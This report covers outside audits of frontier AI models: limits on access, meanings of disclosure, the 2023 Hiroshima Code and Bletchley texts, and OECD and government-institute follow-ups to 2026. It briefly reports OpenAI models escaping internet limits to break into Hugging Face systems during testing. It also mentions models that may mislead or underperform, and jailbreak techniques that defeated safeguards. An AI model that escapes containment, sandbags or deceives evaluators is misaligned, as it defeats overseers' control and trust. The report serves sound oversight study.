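# Outside audits of frontier AI models: access for researchers and publication of results, from the Hiroshima Process and the Bletchley Declaration to 2026

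## What an audit of a frontier AI model is and who could do one

In an audit of a frontier AI model, someone independent of the company that built the model checks that company's claims or practices against evidence and a stated standard, much as accountants audit a company's books. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes as the technology advances. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By autumn 2023 governments were asking developers for outside testing. How much of the testing since then counts as an audit is open to dispute, partly because people use the word for very different things.

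### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the outputs are useful. Some developers let anyone download the weights. Most of the argument about audits concerns models whose weights stay on the developer's servers, while customers send text in and get text back through an app or an API (an interface for other software). An outsider with this access learns only how the model responded to the inputs they tried, and cannot be sure that they tested the same model throughout. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed version without notice when their servers are overloaded, and that updates in the middle of a test have invalidated earlier results.

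The developer has far more information. It holds records of the training data and computing power it used, and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. It often has versions without the usual safety restrictions, which show what the model could do for someone who got round them. It also has its own test results, including those it chose not to publish, as well as incident reports and minutes of the meetings at which executives approved a release. Little of this reaches the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two scores are not fully comparable because the 2025 edition added questions and companies. Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release and with what effects, all of which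 an auditor would care about.

A developer may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used internally before the public could use them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) set out what an outsider would need to know about such use, including whether the models run for seconds or for days without a person steering them, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They found no standard procedure for reporting any of this information.

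*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outsider testing OpenAI's public products would have learned very little about the containment that failed.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Precise details of a safeguard help people who want to break it, and training methods are trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept these reasons and base their case for audits on them. They argue that if the evidence has to stay confidential, someone the public trusts must go in and examine it. They expect public information to become less adequate over time, because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house and more capable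 models may deliberately give misleading answers or underperform. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could do the auditing, so they may have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument does not depend on their affiliations.

### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

To see the difference, suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon, because a classifier (a separate AI filter) blocks harmful answers.

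An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might write 1,000 harmful requests, send them all to the model and count how many get a harmful answer. If none does, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of trials). But this holds only for requests of the same kind as those in the test, and attackers may send other kinds. Guidance from a network of government AI institutes defines an evaluation in this narrow way, as a set of tasks presented to a model (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). It also recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring before they start, since that limits what anyone can claim from the score.

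Red teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A red team tries unusual requests rather than typical ones. It rewords a question, splits it into innocent-looking pieces, or puts it into cipher, and keeps trying until something works or time runs out. One success shows that a filter doesn't always work, but a week without success is much weaker evidence that it does, because the team may have lacked skill or access. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst failure testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

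An auditor would want both sets of results and would also ask whether the filter that the testers attacked is the one now in service, and whether it covers every route into the model, including those used by business customers with special terms and the company's own staff. The auditor would also ask who reviews the filter's alarms and how soon, and whether an earlier test went badly and was left out of the published account. The auditor would find the answers in logs and configuration records and by interviewing staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions into three layers: the model itself, the technical systems around it, and the way the company makes decisions. The claim about the filter involves all three. Findings about the model go out of date fastest because people keep inventing new attacks,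 while decision-making structures change slowly.

An audit also needs a standard, which may be the developer's own safety policy, a law, or good industry practice. Without one, checking whether a company's claims are true can be meaningless. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release would pass. The auditor concludes whether the company meets the standard and states how much confidence that conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence, called assurance levels. The auditor's conclusion is not a guarantee. For decades, the public has taken a clean financial audit to mean there is no fraud, but financial auditors' actual remit is more limited.

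The terms are not settled. Brundage and colleagues define "evaluation" much more broadly than the institutes do, as any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it. They use "assessment" for everything from an informal test to a full audit. Most outside work on frontier models so far has been evaluation or red teaming with black-box access, meaning that testers could only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access, which lets a tester inspect or modify the weights and internal computations, is still rare.

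### Who counts as a third party

A developer can check itself, and most do to some degree. A more formal option is an internal audit department, common in banks and listed companies, which reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it inspects. Gomez and colleagues argue that frontier developers should consider one. Such a department can in principle see everything, but it is still part of the company, and self-certification has a discouraging record elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case in which too much deference to the manufacturer's own checks let commercial pressure override safety.

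A developer can also hire a contractor with skills it lacks, choosing the firm and agreeing the terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add expertise and add independence. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the company. However, hiring an outside firm does not make the work independent, since a company can outsource even its internal audit department.

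A third party is a person or body that the developer neither owns nor directs, but writers disagree about whether someone the developer pays can qualify. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls an audit by a firm under contract to the developer a second-party audit, and treats a third party as someone with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) draws a similar line, counting regulators, journalists and nonprofits as third parties as long as the company has not hired them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses the term in almost the opposite way. It describes a third-party audit as a specific job that an ostensibly independent body takes on, typically under standards fixed beforehand, and says investigations by academics and journalists, however valuable, are not conventionally audits.

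If auditors could not sign any contract with a frontier developer, hardly anyone could audit one, because access to confidential records requires a signed agreement. It seems more useful to ask who sets the scope of the work and whether the auditor could afford to lose the client. Brundage and colleagues read the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI also have only a few large potential clients.

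### The possible auditors

Government AI institutes have had some of the deepest access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and the developers fixed safety problems that the institutes found. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and they dislike giving one institution so much power over AI. They propose that private auditors do the work under government supervision, as in finance.

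Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them, which is a milder form of dependence. It does not need their help to assess models whose weights are public, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen done without company involvement. Apollo Research tests models for scheming and deception. Transluce has published proposals for how evaluators could work inside a developer.

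Commercial firms range from specialists such as Irregular, which measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, to the big accountancy and consulting firms that already sell audits of other kinds of software. Academics can work without a client, but they usually have only the same access as customers, and the developer can withdraw it. One participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lost access to OpenAI's API during a red-teaming study.

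### METR's disclaimer

METR's history shows how loosely people use the word "audit". In early 2023 its staff, then part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Enough people took this for an audit that METR published a correction, which was online by May 2024: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." The staff had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect the decision to release the models. The staff also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. OpenAI gave them several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and they could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). OpenAI described the GPT-4 work as "expert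 red teaming".

METR still rarely calls its work an audit. It labelled its published work of October and November 2026 "external review" and "red-teaming". Brundage and colleagues, including three METR staff, use the word more freely. They describe METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks as "among the first AAL-1 audits", AAL-1 being the lowest of their four grades. In the same paper, they write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. Both statements can be defended if an audit can be shallow, but a reader who sees the word in a company's announcement learns very little without knowing what the auditor saw.

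### Three meanings of disclosure

"Disclosure" causes similar confusion. It can mean the developer's own report, such as a system card, which describes a model at its release, or a risk report, which presents the developer's case about the risks its models pose. The developer decides what to include, apart from anything the law requires. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards refer to outside evaluators only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming who did it.

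It can also mean publication of the auditor's findings. These are in a separate document, and the contract usually determines whether anyone else will read it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe a range of options, from publishing nothing, through a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary or a detailed report. Even a detailed report may have redactions, which are pieces of information removed before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

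Finally, flaw disclosure means reporting a defect to those who can fix it, and later to the public. The timing is difficult because publishing a working method for getting past a bioweapons filter before the developer has fixed it helps attackers, but if the tester never publishes, other developers with the same weakness may not hear of it.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, but the people who had tested the model for the company had no right to publish anything about their tests.

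Four questions have recurred since that year. Who gets access to a developer's models and records, and who makes that choice? What are they allowed to see? What protects them if the developer closes their account or threatens to sue? Who may publish the results, and who may remove material from them first?

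## What the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts of 2023 say about outside testing and disclosure

On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in which the EU also takes part, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Two days later 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. People who want outside audits of frontier models often cite both texts. The Code calls for independent outside testing. The Declaration calls for testing without specifying who should do it, and the summit's plan for outside testers is in a separate statement that fewer countries supported. Neither the Code nor the Declaration contains the word "audit", gives academics a right of access to a model, offers testers legal protection, or sets a penalty for developers that ignore it.

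### How the Code came about, and its legal status

The G7 leaders began the Hiroshima Process at their summit in that city in May 2023, to find a common approach to generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content). On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) drew up a first list of ten principles that developers might follow, such as taking safety measures before release, reporting publicly what models can and cannot do, and sharing information with governments, civil society and academia. None mentions outside testers or audits.

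Outside testers first appeared in the next version, which the European Commission put out for a one-week consultation on 13 October. The first principle in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* called for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", a phrase that stayed in the final texts. The eleventh read "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits". The word "audits" was therefore in a Hiroshima text for about two weeks, but it referred to training data. The G7 wanted developers to have safeguards over personal data, copyrighted material and anything else in the training set that might give a model harmful capabilities. Such an audit checks what is in the data, which is a much smaller task than auditing a company's safety claims, and the draft did not specify who would do the checking.

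The word is missing from the final version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* of 30 October. Principle 11 calls instead for "appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property", and the text gives no reason for the change. In the same seventeen days the G7 expanded other provisions for scrutiny, adding evaluation reports to the list of things developers should share and accountability to the aims of public reporting.

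The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published on the same day, turns the eleven principles into eleven actions and adds detail to most of them. The G7 describes the Code as "voluntary guidance", which companies, universities and public bodies may endorse. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders "welcome" the two documents and call on developers to commit to the Code. The European Commission, in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), presents the Code as a voluntary complement to the binding rules of the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

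Most of the Code's requests use "should", and many use only "encouraged to". A few use "commit", such as the one on paying attention to the risk of chemical and biological weapons, but the Code names no one to check whether companies that endorse it keep these commitments. The G7 seems to have meant the Code as an interim measure, since it asked organisations to follow it while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The process's official website carries the 2023 wording under *Documents of Achievement*, with a promise to review and update it as necessary.

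### What the Code asks developers to do

Only the first six actions in the Code matter for audits. In Action 1, the G7 asks developers to combine their own testing with independent external testing, using methods such as red teaming, at several points in a model's life and especially before release. The tests should look for risks including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, discrimination, disinformation and models that copy themselves. But the Code does not define "independent" or specify who chooses the testers or what they may see. A developer could probably satisfy Action 1 by hiring a contractor of its choice under a non-disclosure agreement. The testing of GPT-4 that METR's staff did for OpenAI would probably satisfy it too, although METR refused to call that work an audit.

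Action 1 also contains the most audit-like sentence in the Code. It says that, to help testers, developers should "seek to enable" traceability of data, methods and decisions while they build a system. In practice that means keeping records good enough for someone to work out later which data went into a model, how the developer trained and tested it, and who decided to release it. An auditor would want these records, but the Code gives no one outside the company permission to read them, and developers need only try to keep them.

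Action 2 covers faults that people find after release, but its wording is weak. The G7 encourages organisations "to consider, for example, facilitating" the discovery and reporting of problems by third parties and users, perhaps through bounties (payments for reporting a fault, common in software security), contests or prizes. A developer could consider this, decide against it, and still be following the Code. The Code also doesn't mention researchers whose testing breaks the developer's terms of use. Someone who finds a serious fault without an invitation has nothing in the Code to cite if the developer closes their account or threatens to sue.

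Action 3 is stronger. It calls on developers to publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should include, "for example", details of the evaluations they ran for safety, security, societal and human rights risks, the model's important limitations, and the results of red teaming to assess whether the model was fit to leave development. A developer that took this seriously would publish bad results as well as the fact that testing took place. But the developer writes the report itself, and the Code doesn't call on it to name its outside testers, describe how much access they had, or let them publish their own account. Action 3 also covers only releases, so it doesn't call for a report on a model that the developer uses only internally.

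Action 4 goes beyond public reports. It asks developers to share information "as appropriate" with other companies, governments, civil society and academia, including evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It also says that "such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights". This condition is reasonable, but the Code sets up no procedure for disputes, so outsiders have nobody to appeal to if a developer decides that an evaluation report reveals too much about how it trained a model.

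Under Action 5, the G7 expects organisations to publish their policies for governing AI and managing its risks. These policies may be useful to auditors. For example, if a developer's policy is not to release a model able to help with cyberattacks until particular safeguards are in place, an outsider with access to the test results and release records could check whether the company had followed it. However, companies write these policies themselves, and a vague policy is easy to meet.

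### Outside testing and limited access to weights

Action 6 is about security and is hard to combine with deep outside testing. The G7 wants developers to keep model weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access", to reduce the risk of theft and unapproved release. It also wants them to guard against insiders, "for example, by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". The concern is serious because anyone who copies the weights has the whole model, can try to train the safeguards out of it, and can pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But a security team would also want to deny outside auditors white-box access to unreleased models.

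Actions 1 and 6 are compatible. Action 6 aims to prevent unauthorised access, and a developer can authorise an auditor. Action 1 asks for testing in secure environments, which a developer could arrange by having auditors work on its own systems, so that no copy of the model leaves its premises. But the Code sets no minimum for how much access an outside tester must have. A developer can therefore describe itself as following the Code whether it lets an auditor inspect the weights on a secure machine or offers only black-box access and cites Action 6 as the reason.

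The UK government had already covered this problem in more detail in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published three days before the Code. It was a guide to help people read the safety policies that companies were releasing ahead of the Bletchley summit. According to the guide, letting evaluators download a model onto their own hardware makes theft or leaks more likely. Unless security is good enough, evaluators might have to use an interface, such as an API, that stops them from taking the weights.

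Within that limit, the guide recommends giving evaluators a lot of access. They should have enough time, and more of it as models become riskier or harder to assess. They should get versions of the model without its safety restrictions, since anyone who steals the model may be able to remove those restrictions. They should be able to fine-tune the model securely, since otherwise they cannot fully assess what would happen if it spread widely. They should also get families of related models that differ in, say, size or training data, so that they can forecast what the next model will do. Where possible, they should be able to study every component of the product, including the filters, because a red team that can test only part of a defence cannot find all its weaknesses.

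None of this requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights, so much of the apparent conflict between Actions 1 and 6 comes from treating access as all or nothing. Some of the conflict is real, because the security worry is greatest when evaluators inspect a model's internal computations. The guide mentions access to "internal metrics" but does not recommend this kind of inspection. More than two years later, specialists were still working on how to allow it safely, as in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026).

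### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host, is mostly about recognising risks and working together on them. In one paragraph on what developers should do, the countries say that those who build frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for keeping it safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. The countries also encourage everyone involved to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure, track and reduce potentially harmful capabilities.

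The Declaration encourages transparency only about plans, so a developer could follow it by publishing a plan for testing its models, without ever publishing a result. The term "context-appropriate" lets the developer judge how much to reveal. The Declaration never uses the words "external", "independent" or "third party", so testing done only by a company's own staff would fit its description.

The countries also set themselves an agenda that includes "increased transparency by private actors", better evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside governments. The last item is the closest the Declaration comes to outside testing, because a government with its own specialists can test a model itself instead of relying on the company's account. But the Declaration does not promise that developers will give those specialists access.

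The Declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duties. The governments "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and they accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. It lists no companies as participants. It matters mostly because of which governments agreed to it, including China, the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, with New Zealand joining in October 2024. A text that all of these governments could accept was unlikely to set up inspections of private companies.

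### Whom the summit expected to test

A smaller group went further on the second day and backed a testing plan. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), which the UK government issued on 2 November, records the views of ten countries and the EU, and of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not among the countries, and Digital Watch reported in *Agreement on testing new AI models between developers and governments* that the Chinese delegation had signed the Declaration but did not endorse the testing plan.

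Under the statement, developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety testing, and governments recognise "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models built in their own countries. The external tests should take place before and after release and concentrate on national security, the safety of the population and significant harm to society. Since only a few countries had frontier developers, this gave most of the responsibility to a few governments, above all the American one. Other governments kept the right to protect their own citizens and could hope to receive the results.

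On these words alone, a government could have fulfilled its role of "seeing that" tests happen by leaving them to a nonprofit or a commercial auditor. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published by the UK government, is more definite. It describes the plan as "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, including through government AI safety institutes. The UK launched its institute at the summit. According to the same summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and those attending committed to work with the UK institute on tests before release. The outside testers in this plan were therefore mainly government bodies, and the statement on testing has no role for academics or nonprofits choosing for themselves what to examine.

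The statement also contains very little about publication. Governments planned to share results with other countries where the developer would release the model, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The statement contains no commitment to show the testers' findings to anyone outside the participating governments and companies, and it does not give the testers a right to publish them.

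The table compares the three texts. The Guiding Principles would have almost the same entries as the Code, with less detail.

| | Hiroshima Code of Conduct, 30 October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 and 2 November 2023 | Chair's statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, using their own testing and "independent external" testing | Not specified, but developers have the main responsibility for safety | Developers, with governments seeing that external evaluations also happen |
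| With what access | Testing in secure environments and limited access to weights; no minimum for outside testers | Not mentioned | Before and after release, but no level of access |
| What is published | Developers' transparency reports and risk policies; evaluation reports shared "as appropriate" | Developers' plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, as far as the context allows | No promise to publish results; governments plan to share them with other countries |
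| Who enforces | Nobody, though the G7 promised proposals for monitoring | Nobody | No international body; governments act under their own laws |

### The case for reading the texts as a basis for audits

The Code arguably contains much of an audit system without using the name. Developers would make their claims in the transparency reports of Action 3 and set the standard in the risk policies of Action 5. The records and documentation in Action 1 would be the evidence, and outside testers could add their own results. A government building an audit scheme on the Code would only have to decide who the auditor is, give the auditor access to the records and require a published conclusion.

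The G7's promise about monitoring supports this reading. In both the Guiding Principles and the Code, the G7 governments promise to draw up proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help hold organisations to what they have endorsed. They would work with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that researches policy, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. Monitoring would be close to an audit if someone other than the company checks whether it does what it endorsed.

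It need not mean that, however, because the commitment was to develop proposals, and the following sentence describes monitoring mechanisms as something "which we may explore to develop". The Code also encourages companies to set up "self-assessment mechanisms", which the Guiding Principles do not mention. When the European Commission consulted on the draft in October, it asked what the monitoring should look like and gave four options: an internationally trusted organisation, national organisations, self-assessment, or no monitoring. An outside audit was therefore one possible result among several. The G7 digital ministers (2023) repeated the promise on 1 December and announced a website that would list the organisations committed to the Code. A public list creates some pressure, but it shows only who has endorsed the Code. A reporting framework run by the OECD eventually followed.

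The word "audit" is absent even though the idea was already in circulation. The UK government's *Emerging processes* lists "independent audits" as one way for outsiders to verify that a company follows its safety policy, though it acknowledges that the market for third-party audits was young. It also recommends letting external parties audit training data too, in a section whose heading closely matches the principle in the G7's draft. The organisations it thanks for their help include the Alignment Research Center, whose staff had tested GPT-4 earlier that year.

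The guide also covers most of what the Code and the Declaration leave out. It says evaluators should be able to share and discuss their results, with restrictions for trade secrets and for information that could do serious harm. It suggests that companies might report how much access the evaluators had and how independent they were. It recommends a "legal safe harbour" for security researchers who report vulnerabilities. It also says researchers should have a fair and transparent way to apply for restricted access, and companies should not turn them down because of past or expected criticism. The guide is a better source to cite than the Code or the Declaration for a 2023 government recommendation of audits.

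The government's guide has even less force than the Code or the Declaration. The government wrote that readers should not treat it as "government policy that must be enacted", and called it a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. Participants at the summit welcomed the guide, according to the chair's summary, but did not adopt it. Neither the Code nor the Declaration explicitly proposes third-party audits. The Code seems compatible with them and likely to give an auditor useful material, while the Declaration seems to offer little beyond general support for testing.

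### What people asked for at the time

Several organisations noticed the gap before the G7 had finished. EY (2023), a large accountancy firm, told the Commission that self-assessment would not be enough for some high-risk and frontier cases, which would need independent verification by competent and possibly accredited experts. It wanted independent certification of whether developers followed the principles, and it asked the G7 to define several terms more precisely, including "audit". EY sells this kind of work, so it had a commercial interest in the proposal, but its request for a definition was a good one. The final text dropped the word "audit" instead of defining it.

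Civil society groups worried more about legal force than about verification. Writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) pointed out in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* that the principles were not binding and that people harmed by an AI system could not use them to complain to a regulator or go to court. The council wanted national and international monitoring bodies that would publish regular reports, and it wanted companies to disclose near misses as well as serious incidents.

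In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, Davies, of the campaign group Connected by Data, asked the G7 to make public disclosure of incidents mandatory and to have developers commit to sharing information rather than "work towards" it. The G7 did neither, and the heading of Action 4 still contains the words "work towards". The group did not comment on the draft principle on data audits because it ran out of space.

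The reaction to Bletchley was warmer, though much of it included similar requests. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directs a research programme on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, welcomed the agreement in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* on the day it appeared. He thought it crucial that companies develop their safety policies further, "with appropriate external oversight by academia, civil society, and government", which goes well beyond what the Declaration asks for. He also warned that the science of evaluation was immature, and called on governments and companies to give outside groups the resources to improve it.

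His team had already compared the policies of the six biggest AI companies with the practices in the UK guide. He described the results in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. No company met all the standards, and none met the standard on outside scrutiny of training data, which the dropped principle might have encouraged. This was a rapid review of published policies, so a company could have been doing more than it had written down. Still, it suggests that in autumn 2023 the companies would not have opened their datasets to outsiders just because a voluntary text recommended it. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that voluntary self-regulation would not be enough, and that regulators needed the power to monitor and intervene at each stage of development, as they can with new medicines.

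Some summit participants held similar views. The chairs' notes on the first day's roundtables, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describe company policies as "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation. They call for standardised benchmarks from "trusted external third parties", such as the new British and American government institutes. According to the UK government's summary of the whole event, participants likewise expected the Hiroshima Code to be a baseline for frontier developers. Some suggested that governments should test models early in training, or that in certain circumstances a developer should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Multiple participants thought that the voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course".

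## How governments followed up the two texts, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the G7 promised proposals for monitoring the Hiroshima Code, and a smaller group at Bletchley planned government-led tests of new models. As a result, the OECD now runs a public questionnaire on how organisations apply the Code, and British and American government institutes have tested some models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers also made commitments that mention third-party evaluators. The questionnaire, the tests and the commitments all depend on the companies' consent.

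### The OECD questionnaire

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) trace the questionnaire to the Trento Declaration of March 2024. In that declaration, the G7 countries committed to monitoring voluntary use of the Code with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a set of questions that summer and launched the final version, with 39 questions, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI answer the questions themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Of the four monitoring options on which the European Commission consulted the public in October 2023, this is closest to self-assessment.

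Two questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* matter most for audits. The first is whether and how an organisation uses "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks. The Code told developers that they should have outside testing, but the OECD only asks about their practice. The second question is what the organisation publishes, with a list of possibilities that includes "details and results" of safety evaluations and the results of red teaming. An organisation could answer both questions fully without naming a tester, describing what the tester could see, or revealing whether the tester was free to publish.

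Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little detail a company can give in its answers. On outside expertise, Anthropic referred readers to the Transparency Hub on its website, and it answered most of the other questions in the same way. On what it publishes, it wrote that its public documentation included everything on the OECD's list. The linked pages may well have been informative, but Anthropic can change them at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company was doing in April 2025.

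Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the AI community and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some model developers relied heavily on policies they had published elsewhere and were vague about how these worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to give more. They also blame the questions, many of which amounted to asking whether an organisation does something, not what exactly it does.

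The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a review of the first 19 reports, says that some organisations rely on third-party audits or expert panels to validate their risk management. It gives no names or findings, and "audit" here could mean anything from a routine information security certificate to a serious review of a model's dangers. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did it, when, and what they found. This seems the most useful change the OECD could make, since it would not have to do any auditing itself.

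### Who answered, and who checks the answers

The OECD's list of reports has 25 entries for 2025 and 35 for 2026, up to the end of November. Most of the organisations that reported do not build frontier models. They include a preparatory school in South Korea, the Paris transport operator RATP and several consultancies.

Among the large developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both years. OECD (2025) named Google among the first reporters, and Google probably reported again in 2026, because the list for each year has an American entry with no name. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined in 2026. Meta and xAI reported in neither year. Amazon reported in 2025 and then, according to OECD (2026), joined Mistral AI and about 50 other organisations in pledging to complete the new version of the questionnaire. By the end of November neither Amazon nor Mistral AI had done so. No Chinese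 organisation is on the list for either year. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to design the questionnaire had reported in the first round.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting in a way that contradicts its report, but in practice a journalist, a whistleblower or an outside auditor would have to discover the problem first. An organisation can also lose its place if it fails to report for over a year. Nine of the 25 organisations from 2025, including Amazon, had not filed again by the end of November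 2026.

Participants also opposed any ranking of the reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records their concern that a ranking could penalise honesty and put organisations off taking part. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits to having no outside testers might score below one that writes something vague. But if no one verifies or compares the reports, a company gains little by being more open than its competitors.

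In May 2026 the OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which has more boxes to tick and fewer open questions than the first version. "Independent third-party red teaming" now has a separate box from internal red teaming, and organisations report whether any government AI institute took part. Another box covers programmes that protect people from legal liability when they report vulnerabilities. The word "auditors" also returned to a Hiroshima document, this time meaning people who check organisations. The framework lists independent auditors among the groups to whom an organisation might open its channels for reporting risks and incidents, and among those with whom it might work on reducing risks.

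These changes make it easier to compare organisations, and the new version is more specific than the Code about who does the testing. But a company can tick the box for third-party red teaming whether it hired a contractor for two days or gave a nonprofit several months with an unreleased model. The question about whether organisations publish their evaluations became weaker, changing from "details and results" in the 2025 version to a "summary of results" in the 2026 version.

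### Testing by government institutes

The Bletchley testing plan depended on companies giving government specialists access. Ten countries and the EU renewed their support for that work on 21 May 2024, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They cited the Bletchley statement on testing and praised the creation of publicly backed institutes.

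Agreements with individual companies set the terms of access. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The companies signed voluntarily. Neither the US nor the UK had a law requiring developers to give the institutes access.

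The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their joint reports in November and December 2024. They examined how well each model could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards and found that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) defeated them in most cases. The Bletchley statement contained no promise that government testers could publish findings unfavourable to a developer, but the institutes did so here.

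The agreements also made the Bletchley wording more concrete by committing named companies to give a named institute access before release. However, a promise of access does not guarantee any of the conditions the UK's 2023 guide had recommended, such as permission to fine-tune. Both joint reports also came out after the models were on sale, too late for the public to question the decision to release them. In 2025 the institutes took their present names, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US.

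### What companies promised at Seoul

On the same day as the governments' statement, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the main American developers along with Mistral AI from France, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai agreed to the commitments even though the Chinese government had not endorsed the testing plan at Bletchley.

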